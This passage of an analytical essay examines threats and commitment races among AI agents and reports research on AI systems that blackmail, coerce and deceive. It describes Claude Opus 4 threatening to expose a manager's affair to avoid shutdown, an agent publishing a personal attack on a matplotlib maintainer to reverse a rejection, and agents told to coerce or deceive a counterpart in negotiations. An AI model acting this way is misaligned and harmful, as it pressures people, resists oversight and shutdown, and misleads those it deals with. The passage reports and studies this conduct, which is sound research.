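Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly, but a three-step method worked much better. In separate prompts, the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated that threat into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation. The final prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so it gave the model no reason to treat the threat as harmless. Extra training worked about as well but had larger side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the training changed the model's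 choices by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step method.

These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them choose only whether to give in. They show that an owner can make a model treat two threats alike, but not that a real threatener would believe this and switch to the surrogate.

### The race to commit first

The table also shows why each side might hurry to make a binding promise before the other does. If the threatener is already certain to carry out its threat, the target loses 150 by refusing and only 100 by yielding, so it yields. If the target is already certain to refuse, the threatener loses 3 by making a threat, so it makes none. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the outcome is the bottom row.

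In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether someone's past malice created the choice they face. Kokotajlo argues that such agents may want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can sometimes be disastrous. Governments face a mild version of this problem, but they take months to pass a law, and everyone can read it. Software could commit in seconds, possibly before its owner understood what the commitment ruled out.

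Toughness may also be easy to adopt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the level of patience specified in an agent's prompt had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gains from trade, accounting for 90% of the variation that the study could explain. An owner can write patience into a prompt whether or not the business is able to wait. If every owner did so, more negotiations would probably fail.

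Researchers disagree about how serious these races would be. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an advanced AI could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

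DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can renegotiate. Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100 and would normally get nothing because their demands are incompatible. Their programs can replace that result with one that is better for both, such as 30 each, but only if both owners have chosen programs that can renegotiate with each other.

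### How current AI agents make and answer threats

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail people on their own. It gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies, according to The Decoder. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

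According to Fortune (2025), the researchers wrote that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, according to its report, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of test runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test. A developer can therefore remove a behaviour from a test within a few model generations, but a perfect score may overstate the improvement. The paper also found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour in different scenarios. Of the released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had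 such training.

The researchers had more success with training examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples looked nothing like the blackmail test, yet they reduced bad behaviour on that test and in a broader assessment. Anthropic still says its audits can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

At least one agent has since tried to coerce someone outside a laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him reverse the decision. We can't estimate from one incident how often this happens.

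In these cases the targets were people. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats between AI agents. In one experiment, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and the researchers told one agent to use coercion. It got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. But up to 44.7% of the negotiations ended without a meeting.

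Smith and colleagues scored the preferred time as 1, an acceptable compromise as 0.5, and no meeting as 0. On this scale, coercion helped the threatener in nine of the 18 model pairings and hurt it in seven. Most of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. These failures resemble the example in which the target refuses a threat and the threatener loses an honest deal. A threatener that could choose its targets would do better than these averages.

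The targets yielded far more often than the 3% of the time needed to make low-effort threats worthwhile. A meeting time is a small concession, though, and agents might resist more if more were at stake. In other experiments, where the target was reviewing the threatener's work, targets that rejected the work usually mentioned the threat explicitly and disregarded it.

Models also differed greatly in how often they made threats. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 runs, despite instructions to use coercion, while several models from other developers threatened readily. If only one company trained its models not to make threats, criminals could still use other companies' models.

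Deception worked better than threats. An agent told to deceive the other got its preferred meeting time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. If agents learned to refuse every threat, some of those making threats would probably switch to deception, which would be a form of displacement.

In early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to serious ones, perhaps because people rarely make pointless threats in the text that models learn from. The researchers then wrote instructions to correct both tendencies, so their main results don't measure how often models yield by default. But the trials suggest that agents built on different models could differ enough in how readily they yield for a threatener to benefit from choosing among them.

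### If refusal could be proved

An optimist can point out that AI agents might solve problems that governments have not. A developer can change how every copy of a model responds to threats, a degree of control that no government has over the families of kidnapping victims. The fall in Claude's blackmail rate suggests that training can change such behaviour quickly. If threateners can see that an agent's policy is to refuse, they have a reason to leave it alone, so its owner benefits even before others adopt the same policy. Surrogate goals could also limit the damage from threats that are carried out anyway, a protection that ransom bans have not given hostages.

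A sceptic can reply that when threats take little effort to make, extortion can be worthwhile even if very few targets yield. Different developers, older models and careless instructions could easily leave 3% of agents willing to yield. Owners can overrule their agents, and concessions may be almost impossible to detect. The programs that make refusal credible in theory are far simpler than the models companies use. Where researchers have tested threats between such models, the targets have often given in.

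Agents that would refuse a threat but can't prove it may still be threatened, because a threatener can't tell them apart from agents that would yield. Suppose 980 of 1,000 agents would refuse and 900 of those can prove it. A threatener will ignore the 900 and concentrate on the other 100, of which 80 would refuse and 20 would yield. It then makes 17.4 per threat on average, although 98% of all agents would refuse.

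On the optimistic view, this pressure would lead more owners to adopt refusal and prove it, until too few agents without such proof were left to be worth threatening. That could work for owners who can survive a threat being carried out. But a hospital whose agent controls patients' records might not be able to promise credibly that it would never give in, however good the proof technology became, and its lack of proof would then show threateners that it was a target.
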